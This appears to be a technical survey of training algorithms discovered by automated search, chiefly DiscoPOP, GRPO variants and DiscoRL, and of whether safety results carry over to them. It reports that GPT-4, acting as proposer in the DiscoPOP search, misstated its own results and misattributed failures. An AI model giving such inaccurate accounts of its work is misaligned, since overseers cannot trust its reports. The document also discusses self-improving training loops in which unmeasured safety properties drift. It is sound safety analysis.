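# Safety properties of training algorithms discovered by AI systems

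## Training algorithms, automated search and what it means to call an algorithm safe

A training algorithm is the procedure that uses data or experience to change a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. It consists of a loss function, an update rule and the settings of both. The loss function, also called an objective, is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes, and the update rule converts experience into new weights. For most of the history of machine learning, people designed these parts by hand, using derivation, intuition and a lot of trial and error. Automated searches now do part of this work. A program, often a language model, proposes a training algorithm, a second program trains a model with it and measures the result, and the search continues from the algorithms that scored well. An algorithm found this way is called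 a discovered algorithm.

Developers also try to make models safe during training, for instance by teaching them to refuse dangerous requests. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from models trained on objectives written by people. It is unclear how much of that evidence applies when a machine writes the objective.

### Learning from preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Preference training uses a dataset of comparisons to shift those probabilities. Each comparison contains a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l (w for "winner", l for "loser"). Typically, a human rater has ranked the two answers. If the prompt asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi network, the chosen answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of instructions.

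Before this training starts, developers freeze a copy of the model. The frozen copy is the reference model, and it serves as the point from which they measure change. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the margin ρ of a pair is

ρ = (log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)) − (log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x))

The quantity ρ is how much more the trained model favours the chosen answer over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference model does. The two models are identical at the start of training, so ρ is zero for every pair.

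Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a loss on this quantity. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimises the average over all pairs of

log(1 + exp(−βρ))

This loss is about 0.69 when ρ is zero, falls towards zero as the margin grows, and rises almost linearly when the model favours the wrong answer.

The DPO loss is derived from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, developers first fit a reward model to the raters' choices, then train the language model to maximize reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that problem, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales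 the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels that term and leaves βρ. The loss then follows from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choice in which the chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference in reward.

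The setting β controls how far the model can move from the reference. With β = 0.1, a pair that has reached a margin of 10 still affects the weights with a bit more than half its initial strength. With β = 0.5, the same margin leaves about one percent. The model therefore stays closer to the reference when β is large, because each pair's effect fades at a smaller margin.

Because ρ is a difference, it can be the same whether the refusal becomes more or less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the refusal by 2 and that of the instructions by 12. The margin is 10, the same as if the refusal had risen by 5 and the instructions had fallen by 5, so the loss is also the same. But in the first case the refusal has become less likely, and the lost probability has gone to answers that no rater looked at.

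DPO's loss is one of many that can be written as f(βρ), where f can be any function that returns a single number. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) give this general form in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. With the hinge function max(0, 1 − βρ), training pushes the margin up with constant strength until βρ reaches 1, then stops. With the squared function (βρ − 1)², training pulls the margin back down if βρ exceeds 1. With DPO, the upward push weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. DiscoPOP, the loss discovered in that work, uses another f, which a language model proposed.

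### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards instead of copying chosen answers. It acts and receives a reward, and an update rule then changes its policy, the probabilities with which it picks its next action. The usual example for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it to train a widely known reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

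GRPO starts by sampling a group of answers to one question and giving each a reward r. It then compares every answer with its siblings:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The result A_i is the advantage of answer i. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem. Two are right and earn a reward of 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero.

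Two mechanisms limit how much training changes the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push an answer's probability beyond a set ratio of its value when the model wrote the answer. A KL term penalises distance from a reference model, much as in preference learning.

Small choices inside this recipe have consequences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the group's answers vary little. Removing the division fixes this, but gives less weight to hard questions that the model almost always gets wrong and occasionally gets right. Settings also differ between uses of GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained with reinforcement learning alone, Guo and colleagues sampled 16 answers, set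 the coefficient to 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. These settings left the model much freer to move away from its starting point.

These parts can easily be changed separately, which makes GRPO attractive to search over. *OR Else* (2026) treats the advantage formula and the policy loss as separate design choices, and replaces the policy loss while keeping the advantage formula. In *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026), an evolutionary search can change the shape of the loss, the clipping, the weighting of advantages, the filtering of answer groups and the treatment of the KL term. The KL term matters for safety because it keeps the new model close to the old one, including whatever good behavior the old one had. A search that ranks candidates on programming problems can weaken this term if doing so raises the programming score.

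### The two loops and the selection score

A search for training algorithms consists of one loop inside another. The inner loop trains one model with one candidate algorithm, and the outer loop compares candidates and proposes new ones. For example, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure to train simulated robots. The candidate algorithm contains a small neural network with parameters φ. In each round, the outer loop makes many slightly altered copies of φ, trains agents from scratch with each copy, records their reward at the end of training, and moves φ in the direction of the copies that did well.

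Whatever the outer loop uses to rank candidates is the selection score. Write z for a candidate algorithm, M(z) for the model that the inner loop produces with it, and S for the selection score. The outer loop looks for

z* = the z that maximises E( S( M(z) ) )

where E is the average over the randomness of training and testing. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, state the goal of their search system POISE in nearly these terms, with a function that boils several benchmark results down to one number.

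This formula matters for safety because only S affects the ranking. If S measures only accuracy in mathematics, a candidate that raises that accuracy by half a point moves up, even if it also halves the rate at which the model refuses dangerous requests.

The other is that nobody can compute E. Training runs are expensive, so a search estimates the average from one or a few runs, and the top candidate's estimate is partly due to luck. The winner therefore needs a held-out test, an evaluation that was not used to score either the training run or the search. *Discovered, Not Designed* ranked candidates on 408 programming problems with public tests, then checked transfer on 423 problems with private ones, using a different model size and training length. This is a demanding check, though a failure would not show which change caused it. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates practice tasks for discovery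 systems, reports that the algorithms with the best scores on the search's own tasks generally did not transfer well to held-out ones. The two algorithms it highlights for good transfer were not the top scorers.

### What a discovered algorithm looks like

Some discovered algorithms are formulas. DiscoPOP, for example, is a loss function that fits on one line, and a reader who knows some calculus can plot it and see where its gradient is large and where it is near zero.

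Other discovered algorithms are neural networks. In DiscoRL, a network defines the loss from which agents learn. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, present DiscoRL as an alternative to rules that people write down as equations. Researchers can run and probe the network, but they cannot read it as they would an equation.

A program is the most open-ended form a candidate can take. In POISE, each candidate specifies a complete training procedure, including the loss, the advantage formula and their settings, and the search can change several of these at once.

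The boundaries are not fixed. After their search had produced a network, Lu and colleagues, in the 2022 work on simulated robots, studied its behaviour and wrote a closed formula that captured its main features. (They abbreviated the result to DPO, which has nothing to do with direct preference optimization.)

The form of a discovered algorithm limits what people can check before a training run. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of finding algorithms and rated how easy the results were to interpret, a quality they connect to safety. They rated neural networks as bad, formulas fitted to imitate those networks as medium, and code from a language model as good, partly because the language model explains its proposals in plain text. These ratings are subjective, and an explanation that comes with code need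 not be correct. The language model also tended to propose algorithms similar to its starting point. In one setting, its best optimiser was very similar to Adam, the standard human-designed optimiser from which the search had started. A near-copy of a familiar algorithm is easier to trust than an unfamiliar one, but Goldie and colleagues measured reward in games and robot simulations and did not test safety.

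### What a safety result is about

Suppose a company trains a chatbot with DPO and sends it 1,000 harmful requests. The chatbot complies with 20 of them. The company then replaces DPO with a discovered loss and changes nothing else.

| | First run | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters | the same |
| Dataset | 10,000 preference pairs | the same |
| Objective | DPO | discovered loss |
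| Settings | β = 0.1, one pass, one seed | the same numbers |
| Trained model | model A | model B |
| Evaluation | 1,000 requests, automatic grader | the same requests and grader |
| Harmful answers | 20 | unknown |

The figure of 20 describes a model that the company no longer intends to release, even though only one ingredient of the recipe has changed. The row for settings is also less reassuring than it looks, because the effect of β depends on the loss function. When Lu and colleagues tested candidate losses in the DiscoPOP search, they replaced DPO and kept the same hyperparameters, which is the right way to run a fair comparison. But at β = 0.1 and a margin of 20, the hinge loss's gradient with respect to the margin is zero, while DPO's is still about a quarter of its initial size. The same β can therefore leave models trained with different losses at quite different distances from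 the reference model.

The 2 percent in this example is a safety property of a model, because it describes one set of weights under one evaluation. A safety property of an algorithm describes the models that the algorithm tends to produce over a stated range of data, seeds, settings and model sizes. An example would be that on ten specified datasets, with β between 0.05 and 0.5 and models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, at least 95 percent of runs with this loss raise the rate of harmful answers by less than one percentage point. Testing a single trained model is not enough to establish such a claim.

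Even the random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, can affect how harmful a fine-tuned model appears. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning runs with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a model with one billion parameters had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, though some of that difference came from randomness in the model's answers. A developer who trained a model once with each of two loss functions and saw the same gap could easily attribute it to the choice of loss.

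*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) comes closer to evidence about an algorithm. It reports safety separately for each starting model, each sequence of DPO training and each value of β, averaged over three seeds and two automatic evaluators. It tests each trained model with the evaluator that did not supply that model's training data. The results still apply only to DPO. Users may also interact with a system that adds safeguards to the trained model, and its safety can differ from the model's own. Guo and colleagues rated the inherent safety of DeepSeek-R1 as moderate, but as superior once they had coupled the model with an external risk control system.

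### Carry-over

Carry-over is the assumption that a safety result obtained with one training algorithm also holds for another. A developer who adopts a discovered algorithm can accept this assumption, run new safety tests, or withhold trust until there is some reason for it.

The argument for accepting it is that the data and the starting model may largely determine how the trained model behaves. If the preference pairs reward refusals, any sensible loss should teach refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It attributes 49 percent of the variation in how often 150 models' refusals fail to the pretraining data, 32 percent to the pretraining run and 19 percent to the seed of later training. However, the study used the same objectives for all 150 models, so it could not measure the objective's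 share.

Running a new test on the trained model avoids the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, prove that independent evaluation of one fixed model can support a guarantee about that model however it was trained, so it does not matter whether a person or a machine found the loss. The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirements that the evaluators sampled, and it does not cover the model produced by the next training run. If developers feed the test results back into the search, the test becomes part of the selection score and they need a new one.

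The way a discovered algorithm came about is a good reason to withhold trust, but a weaker one than it seems. DPO is derived from a stated goal, high reward without much drift from the reference model. A discovered loss may have no justification except a high score, and the search could have sacrificed anything the score left out. But DPO's derivation concerns fidelity to raters' preferences and guarantees nothing about harmful requests the raters never saw. Requiring a justification beyond performance would also count against many human-designed losses. Their advantage is a track record with many models and datasets. How far that record is evidence about a discovered loss depends on how strongly the objective affects refusals and other safe behaviour when the data and starting model stay fixed.

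## Preference losses proposed by a language model

DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) is a loss function that GPT-4 proposed for training other language models. Lu and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS in 2024 and published the prompts, the code for the best candidates and the log of one search. These are detailed enough to trace a discovered objective from the first prompt to the settings in which it fails.

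### How the search worked

The prompt gave GPT-4 the role of a machine learning researcher testing loss functions. It included code for four human-designed losses and the score of each. GPT-4 had to answer with a short rationale, a name and a new loss function in Python. For each comparison, the function takes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers under both the trained model and the reference model, and it returns one number. The prompt set β to 0.05, encouraged GPT-4 to draw on published work, and set the goal of maximising performance on a downstream task.

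Unit tests then ran the new code. If it crashed or returned output of the wrong shape, GPT-4 got the error message and tried again. Code that passed replaced DPO in the last stage of an existing training recipe, with every other setting unchanged. The starting model was a version of Google's open 7-billion-parameter model, Gemma, already trained to follow instructions. Training it for two passes over a public dataset of about 7,000 comparisons took half an hour on eight GPUs.

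The trained model then answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. GPT-4 marked the answers from 0 to 10, and the average mark was the selection score. GPT-4 received that score and wrote the next candidate, and the search went through about 100 candidates. Sakana AI, which ran the project with researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, also tried Gemini-1.5 and Llama-3 as proposers. Both could generally write suitable losses, but the company chose GPT-4 to see what a frontier model could do.

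The log shows that GPT-4 misinterpreted its own results. Its first candidate scored 7.709, but GPT-4 wrote that this loss had outperformed two human-designed losses that had scored higher (7.881 and 7.840). Later it proposed giving more weight to the model's recent decisions, but the code it wrote weights comparisons by their position in the batch, which is unrelated to when the decisions were made. When that candidate did reasonably well, GPT-4 wrote that emphasising recent decisions might help, and it developed the idea into its next proposal, PADLL. PADLL was one of the best losses of the search, which shows that a search like this can find a good loss even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

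A coding mistake also led GPT-4 to a wrong conclusion. One of its candidate losses was supposed to apply label smoothing, a technique that keeps a model from becoming overconfident. Instead, the code gave 45 percent of the weight to DPO's loss and 55 percent to the same loss with the chosen and rejected answers swapped, so training slightly favored the rejected answers. The unit tests did not catch this, and the trained model scored 6.425, the lowest value in the log. GPT-4 attributed the low score to label smoothing and moved on to another idea.

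### The selection score and the held-out tests

Seven discovered losses beat DPO on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues then ran held-out tests. In one, AlpacaEval 2.0, a GPT-4 model compares the trained model's answer to an instruction with GPT-4's own answer and picks the better one. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. For another, on summarisation, they trained new models on about 8,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and a GPT-4 judge compared the models' summaries with ones that people had preferred.

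| Loss | MT-Bench (selection score) | AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4, % | The same, length-controlled, % | Summaries: win rate against human-preferred ones, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97 | 12.81 ± 0.66 | 88.27 ± 1.07 |
| DPO, officially released model | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00 | 14.73 ± 0.71 | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 ± 0.92 | 11.41 ± 0.57 | 84.71 ± 1.21 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04 | 14.89 ± 0.66 | 88.54 ± 1.05 |
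| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02 | 14.78 ± 0.67 | 87.63 ± 1.10 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 ± 0.83 | 10.67 ± 0.57 | 79.84 ± 1.35 |

DBAQL had the best selection score but did no better than DPO on either held-out test. Its formula suggests that it differs little from DPO. It blends DPO's loss, at a slightly higher β, with an exponential loss, and gives the DPO part more weight as the variance of the margins in the batch grows. Once that variance exceeds 5, the DPO part has more than 99 percent of the weight. PFL, which GPT-4 coded without β, also beat DPO on the selection score but had the lowest raw win rates of all the losses on both held-out tests.

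DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven discovered losses on MT-Bench. Lu and colleagues chose to focus on it after the held-out tests, partly for its results there and partly for its unusual shape. This is a reasonable way to choose a loss to study, but it means that DiscoPOP's held-out scores probably slightly overstate its performance. The held-out tests also use the same type of judge as the selection score, so a loss that taught the model to write in a style GPT-4 rates highly would do well on both.

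Some or all of DiscoPOP's lead over DPO may be noise. The first candidate in the log is DPO's loss with ρ replaced by ρ − 0.1, which at β = 0.05 changes the initial gradient by 0.25%. Although the two losses are practically the same, the candidate scored 7.709 and DPO scored 7.888. That gap of 0.18 is twice DBAQL's lead over DPO and six times DiscoPOP's.

Results on AlpacaEval are similar. DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 is two points above DPO's, or about 1.4 standard errors of the difference if the two results are treated as independent. After length control, DiscoPOP and the officially released DPO model are level. Lu and colleagues found DiscoPOP clearly ahead of the other leading losses on one measure, the length-controlled win rate against the model from which training started, where it reached 65.2 percent and DPO reached 63.3. But the released DPO model, nominally trained with the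 same recipe, reached 59.9, so the two DPO models differed by more than DiscoPOP's lead. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for random variation between training runs.

DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO in three of four summarisation comparisons. The results suggest that DiscoPOP is about as good as DPO at training a 7-billion-parameter model to chat and summarise, but they do not establish that it is better.

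### The loss near zero

DiscoPOP's two ingredients are the logistic loss that DPO uses and the exponential loss. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) had already listed the exponential loss among the known functions that could serve as new preference losses. GPT-4 contributed the way of mixing them, in which the weights depend on the margin itself. With x = βρ, τ = 0.05 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the loss is

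f(x) = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x)

The sigmoid σ rises from 0 to 1 as its input grows, so the loss shifts from almost purely logistic when x is well below zero to almost purely exponential when x is well above zero. Because τ is small, nearly all of this shift happens between x = −0.2 and x = 0.2.

Training starts inside that region, since ρ is zero for every pair. The slope of the loss is

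f′(x) = σ(x/τ)(1 − σ(x/τ))/τ · (e^(−x) − log(1 + e^(−x))) − (1 − σ(x/τ))/(1 + e^x) − σ(x/τ) · e^(−x)

At x = 0 the sigmoid is 0.5, so the first term is (0.25/0.05) × (1 − 0.693) = 1.534. The other two terms are −0.25 and −0.5, so the slope is about +0.78, compared with −0.5 for DPO at the same point.

A positive slope means that the loss rises as the model comes to favour the chosen answer. The slope is positive at x = 0 because a small increase in x shifts weight from the logistic loss, which equals 0.693 there, to the exponential loss, which equals 1. Both losses fall as x increases, but the shift in weight raises the combined loss by more than these falls lower it.

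| x | Margin ρ at β = 0.05 | Slope of DPO's loss | Slope of DiscoPOP's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −10 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| −0.119 | −2.4 | −0.53 | 0 (local minimum) |
| 0 | 0 | −0.50 | +0.78 |
| 0.072 | 1.4 | −0.48 | 0 (local maximum) |
| 0.15 | 3 | −0.46 | −0.63 |
| 0.50 | 10 | −0.38 | −0.61 |
| 1.00 | 20 | −0.27 | −0.37 |

At the start every pair has the same slope, so DiscoPOP's gradient is DPO's gradient multiplied by −1.57. The first step of plain gradient descent therefore goes in the opposite direction to DPO's and makes the rejected answers more likely relative to the chosen ones. If nothing else happened, each pair would move from a loss of 0.847 at x = 0 to the local minimum near x = −0.12, where the loss is 0.786. At β = 0.05 that is a margin of −2.4, so the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one would be about a tenth of those under the reference model. To get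 to larger positive x instead, a pair has to pass a local maximum at x = 0.07, where the loss is 0.878.

Most pairs do escape, or the trained models would not have scored as they did. They probably escape because the trap is narrow. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, often hundreds, so a few noisy updates can move a margin by more than the 3.8 units between the minimum and the hump. Lu and colleagues suggest that the odd region might help by adding randomness or acting as a kind of curriculum, but they did not test either idea.

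They describe the loss as having "negative gradients at the starting point". For the published formula this is the wrong sign if "gradient" has its usual meaning, the derivative of the loss. The wording makes sense if it refers to the direction in which training pushes the margin, which is minus the derivative. (Lu and colleagues also print a version of the formula with a sign error in its first term. The formula above agrees with their code.)

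Away from zero, the difference from DPO is subtler but may matter more for safety. DPO's gradient is largest on pairs the model ranks wrongly and shrinks on pairs it ranks correctly. DiscoPOP's gradient is about the same size at margins of −10 and +10. PADLL departs further from DPO by halving the gradient whenever the margin is negative. If a dataset consists mostly of helpful answers with a few refusals, training on the helpful answers could drive the refusals' margins below zero. DPO would then apply a larger gradient to the refusal pairs than to the rest, while PADLL would apply less than half of DPO's gradient to them. An average score for chat quality would barely reflect the difference because there are so few refusals.

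Lu and colleagues tracked how often models trained with four of the losses favoured the chosen answer on evaluation pairs, and DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy. They mention this as a curiosity, since it shows that accuracy on pairs does not track MT-Bench scores well. But when the pairs encode safety preferences, accuracy on them measures more directly than MT-Bench scores whether the model learned those preferences.

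Lu and colleagues suspect that the local minimum helps by catching noisy or mislabelled pairs and so stopping them from misleading the model. In an experiment with film reviews, 1.35 percent of the training pairs ended up between the minimum and the hump, and the two reviews in those pairs were much closer in sentiment (an average difference of 0.98, against 3.86 over all pairs). This evidence is weaker than it looks. The published averages are 4.09 for pairs to the left of the minimum and 1.14 for pairs to the right of the hump, which fit the overall average of 3.86 only if someone swapped them by mistake. With the correction, pairs to the left of the minimum average 1.14, so they are near-ties too. DPO might also leave near-ties close to zero, but the analysis includes no comparison with DPO. The loss also depends only on the margin, so it cannot separate a mislabelled pair from a correctly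 labelled one that is hard for the model.

The shape of DiscoPOP's loss also limits which existing theory applies to it. For instance, the analysis in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) assumes that the loss decreases around the starting margin, which is true of DPO's loss but not DiscoPOP's.

### Failures at other values of β

GPT-4 wrote every candidate loss for β = 0.05, and the search tested them only at that value. Lu and colleagues later tried nine values of β between 0.01 and 5 on a smaller task, in which GPT-2 learns to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a separate classifier rates the sentiment.

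DiscoPOP worked for values of β from 0.025 to 1. At the lower end of that range, it achieved a higher reward than DPO while drifting less from the reference model. At β = 0.01, the model still wrote mostly negative reviews and received a reward of about 0.15, whereas a clearly positive review would score close to 1. At β = 2.5 and β = 5, the loss spiked, training collapsed, and the model then produced no valid output.

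Lu and colleagues think that the run at 0.01 got stuck in the local minimum, and the arithmetic is consistent with this. The minimum is at x = −0.119 for every β, and the margin is ρ = x/β, so when β falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the minimum moves from a margin of −2.4 to −11.9 and the hump from 1.4 to 7.2. The distance between them becomes five times as large, on a task with short answers whose log-probabilities vary less. The model ended up doing the opposite of what the preference data was meant to teach. The formula doesn't depend on what the answers are about, so if the pairs had been refusals and harmful instructions, a stuck model would have come to favour the harmful instructions.

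Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse at high β to a steep gradient near the hump and suggest limiting the size of updates. Numerical overflow is another possibility. Computers that store numbers in 32 bits cannot represent e^(−x) once x falls below about −89, so they record infinity. The formula then multiplies this infinity by a weight that has rounded to zero, which gives an undefined result. A margin of −36 is enough to cause this at β = 2.5, while β = 0.05 would require a margin of about −1,770, which will not occur.

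The name DiscoPOP refers to two algorithms. In GPT-4's code, the mixing weight is σ(ρ), without β. Lu and colleagues changed this to σ(βρ/0.05) so that β would keep its usual role, and they used the corrected version for the film reviews. The two versions are identical only at β = 0.05. In GPT-4's version, the slope at the starting point has the wrong sign only if β is below about 0.10, but the correction gave it the wrong sign at every β.

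A safety result for DiscoPOP would have to state the version of the loss and the value of β, as well as the data and the model. DPO users routinely adjust β. Doing so with DiscoPOP works over a fairly wide range, but outside that range it reverses the preference or makes the model unusable, with little warning.

### No test of harmlessness

Lu and colleagues note that language models can produce harmful, dangerous and unethical text, and they present preference training as the remedy. They did not measure whether DiscoPOP reduces such output. Their appendices describe evaluations on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, summaries, and film reviews, the last with sentiment scores and distance from the reference model. None of these evaluations includes harmful requests or a count of refusals. The evaluation scripts in their public code cover the same four tasks. The training data was a mixture of multi-turn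 conversations, instruction following, and comparisons chosen to cover truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

The distance measurement comes closest to being reassuring. On the film reviews at low β, DiscoPOP earned the same reward with less drift from the reference model. If the reference model refuses dangerous requests, a loss with this property might preserve more of those refusals. But the distance is an average over ordinary prompts, and a model can stay close to its reference on average while changing a lot on the rare prompts that matter. The film review experiment also couldn't test whether refusals survive, because GPT-2 had none to lose.

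A direct test would have required little compute. Training takes half an hour per model, so ten runs with DPO and ten with DiscoPOP would take ten hours on the same eight GPUs. The evaluation could then count harmful answers from all twenty models. Sakana AI has also released trained models, which outsiders could examine without training their own.

Lu and colleagues call their work a small step towards language models that improve their own code, and warn that this "could potentially result in unintended behaviors". They also mention deliberate misuse of the search and recommend a content filter on all outputs. Sakana AI's announcement treats self-improvement as the aim and describes a future system in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to its own training and benefits from the results. In such a system, a property that nobody measures can drift over many rounds, as each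 model helps to design the training of the next.

Anyone can use the loss by changing one setting. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists "discopop" among its options. The entry states that DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on film reviews, summarisation and AlpacaEval. The published results do not support this claim for summarisation, and the entry includes no warning about β.

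### Later searches for preference losses

Several of DiscoPOP's problems arise because GPT-4 could submit any function that ran. In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024, previously titled *Learning Loss Landscapes in Preference Optimization*), Alfano, Sapora and colleagues restricted the search to losses built from small neural networks whose output can only rise when their input rises. Every loss in this family rewards the model for making the chosen example more likely relative to the rejected one, so a wrong-way slope like DiscoPOP's cannot occur.

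The search used simulated robots, where the true reward is known. A four-legged robot that could already walk had to learn to walk without using one of its legs, given 1,280 comparisons. The outer loop worked as in *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, with 256 altered copies of the loss in each round. An agent trained directly on the task earned a reward of about 3,900.

When 30 percent of the preference labels were wrong, DPO reached 1,519 and the best human-designed method reached 2,049. A loss that the search had found under those conditions reached 3,417. Most human-designed losses make their largest updates on pairs that the model gets wrong. The discovered loss instead relies on plain imitation of the chosen example for those pairs, and pushes the two examples apart only once the model already prefers the chosen one. PADLL shows the same tendency, and DiscoPOP shows it more weakly.

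The results depended heavily on the conditions of the search. One loss, found on data that mixed good and bad demonstrations, scored 3,153 on that data but −3,967 when 30 percent of the labels were wrong. SimPO, the best of the human-designed methods on clean labels, did almost as badly on the noisy ones, scoring −3,828.

The losses whose components were all shaped by the search did best on the robot task but performed poorly when Alfano and colleagues used them to train language models. They suspect overfitting, because the search had used the losses only over a narrow range of inputs, and the curves are irregular outside that range. With sparse data, a loss that keeps adjusting the model on pairs it already gets right may also change the model too much. Losses from a more restricted search, which had in effect rediscovered a human-designed method called CPO, did about as well as CPO.

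Alfano and colleagues then used what they had learned to write a loss by hand. It begins with imitation, shifts gradually to comparisons, and keeps pushing the model toward the chosen answer after the model already prefers it. Its best version had the highest raw AlpacaEval win rate in all three combinations of model and dataset, for example 35.4 percent against 30.7 for DPO, although DPO was ahead in one of the three after length control. People had carried an idea over from robots to language models by extracting it from the machine-made formula and rebuilding it. The formula itself did not transfer, even though the test was of ordinary performance, which is much easier to measure than safety.

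*AutoPref* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses losses written by a language model, but adds a screening stage. It addresses combinatorial optimisation, such as finding short delivery routes or scheduling factory jobs, so its results do not apply directly to language models. A neural network builds many solutions to a problem, and the loss teaches it to prefer the better of any two. The search first looks for a program that sets the loss for each pair, then for a second that sets how much weight each pair gets.

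Before a candidate receives any training time, it has to pass four checks:

- The code runs fast enough and returns finite values and gradients.
- When the preferred and the less preferred solution change places, the gradients change sign.
- The loss stays the same when all costs are rescaled or shifted.
- A weighting program gives noticeably different weights to different pairs.

The search tests each candidate loss that passes screening by briefly training an untrained network and a partly trained one, so that a loss cannot win merely by speeding up the first steps. The final losses produced better solutions than the human-designed preference losses in all twelve test settings, including problem sizes that the search had not used. Gu and colleagues ran a separate search for each type of problem because the best human-designed loss differed between problems. On one routing problem, the human-designed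 loss PO4COPs came within 0.17 percent of the best known solution, and another, BOPO, came within 1.15 percent. On a scheduling problem, BOPO did better, with solutions 8 percent worse than the reference, compared with 37 percent for PO4COPs.

Screening a loss before training takes seconds and is an obvious technique to adopt for language models. The swap check, as Gu and colleagues describe it, compares the signs of the gradients before and after the two solutions change places. A loss that always favoured the worse solution would also reverse its signs, so it would pass unless the check confirmed which sign is correct. Without that confirmation, DiscoPOP's loss would pass at x = 0, where its slope has the wrong sign in both orders. It would fail only on a pair with |x| between about 0.07 and 0.12, where its slope has the wrong sign in only one order.

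A stricter rule, that the loss must fall as the margin grows, would reject DiscoPOP, even though DiscoPOP trained good chat models at β = 0.05. A developer who cares about safety might accept that, given what happened at 0.01. But Alfano and colleagues built this rule into their search, and their best losses on robots still failed on language models. Such checks can rule out a loss that pushes a model in the wrong direction, but developers have to train a model with the loss and test it to find out whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

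## Reinforcement-learning rules learned from experience

An update rule for reinforcement learning can be a trained neural network, which leaves no formula to inspect as there is with DiscoPOP. Google DeepMind has published two such systems, Learned Policy Gradient in 2020 and the much stronger DiscoRL in 2025. Almost all the evidence about them comes from games.

### Learned Policy Gradient

In most reinforcement learning, people decide what the agent should predict, usually a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. They also write the rules for how experience changes that estimate and how the estimate affects the policy. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), a network that determines both what the agent predicts and what these rules are.

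After each short stretch of play, LPG receives the rewards, the probabilities of the chosen actions, the agent's predictions and a signal that marks the end of an episode. Its inputs leave out what is on the screen and what the actions do, so one network can train agents in very different environments. For each step it outputs a number π̂ and a target ŷ, and the agent's weights move in the direction

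∇ log π(a|s) · π̂ − α ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

The first term makes action a more likely in situation s when π̂ is positive, and less likely when π̂ is negative. The second term, weighted by a setting α, pulls the agent's prediction y, a list of 30 numbers, towards the target. These numbers have no preset meaning, and they become useful only if LPG learns to base its later outputs on them.

Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grids in which an agent collects objects. Agents trained with LPG then beat human scores on 14 Atari games, but LPG performed worse on Atari as a whole than A2C, a standard human-designed method. The 30 numbers came to work much like a value function. A small separate network could estimate the true values from them almost as accurately as from conventional estimates.

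Conventional value estimates have been proven to converge, at least in worlds small enough to list every state. LPG has no such proof, and Oh and colleagues pointed out that its predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. They tested this in 128 grid worlds, where predictions from two random starting points ended up nearly identical. They also warned that a learned rule may pick up unintended bias from its training environments.

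### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL applies the same idea with harder environments and far more computing power. Oh and colleagues published it in *Nature* as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. Each agent outputs its policy π(s), a prediction y(s) about the current situation, and a prediction z(s, a) about each available action. Both predictions start without any meaning. The agent also outputs an estimate of each action's value and an auxiliary prediction about the policy, and people chose the purpose of these two outputs.

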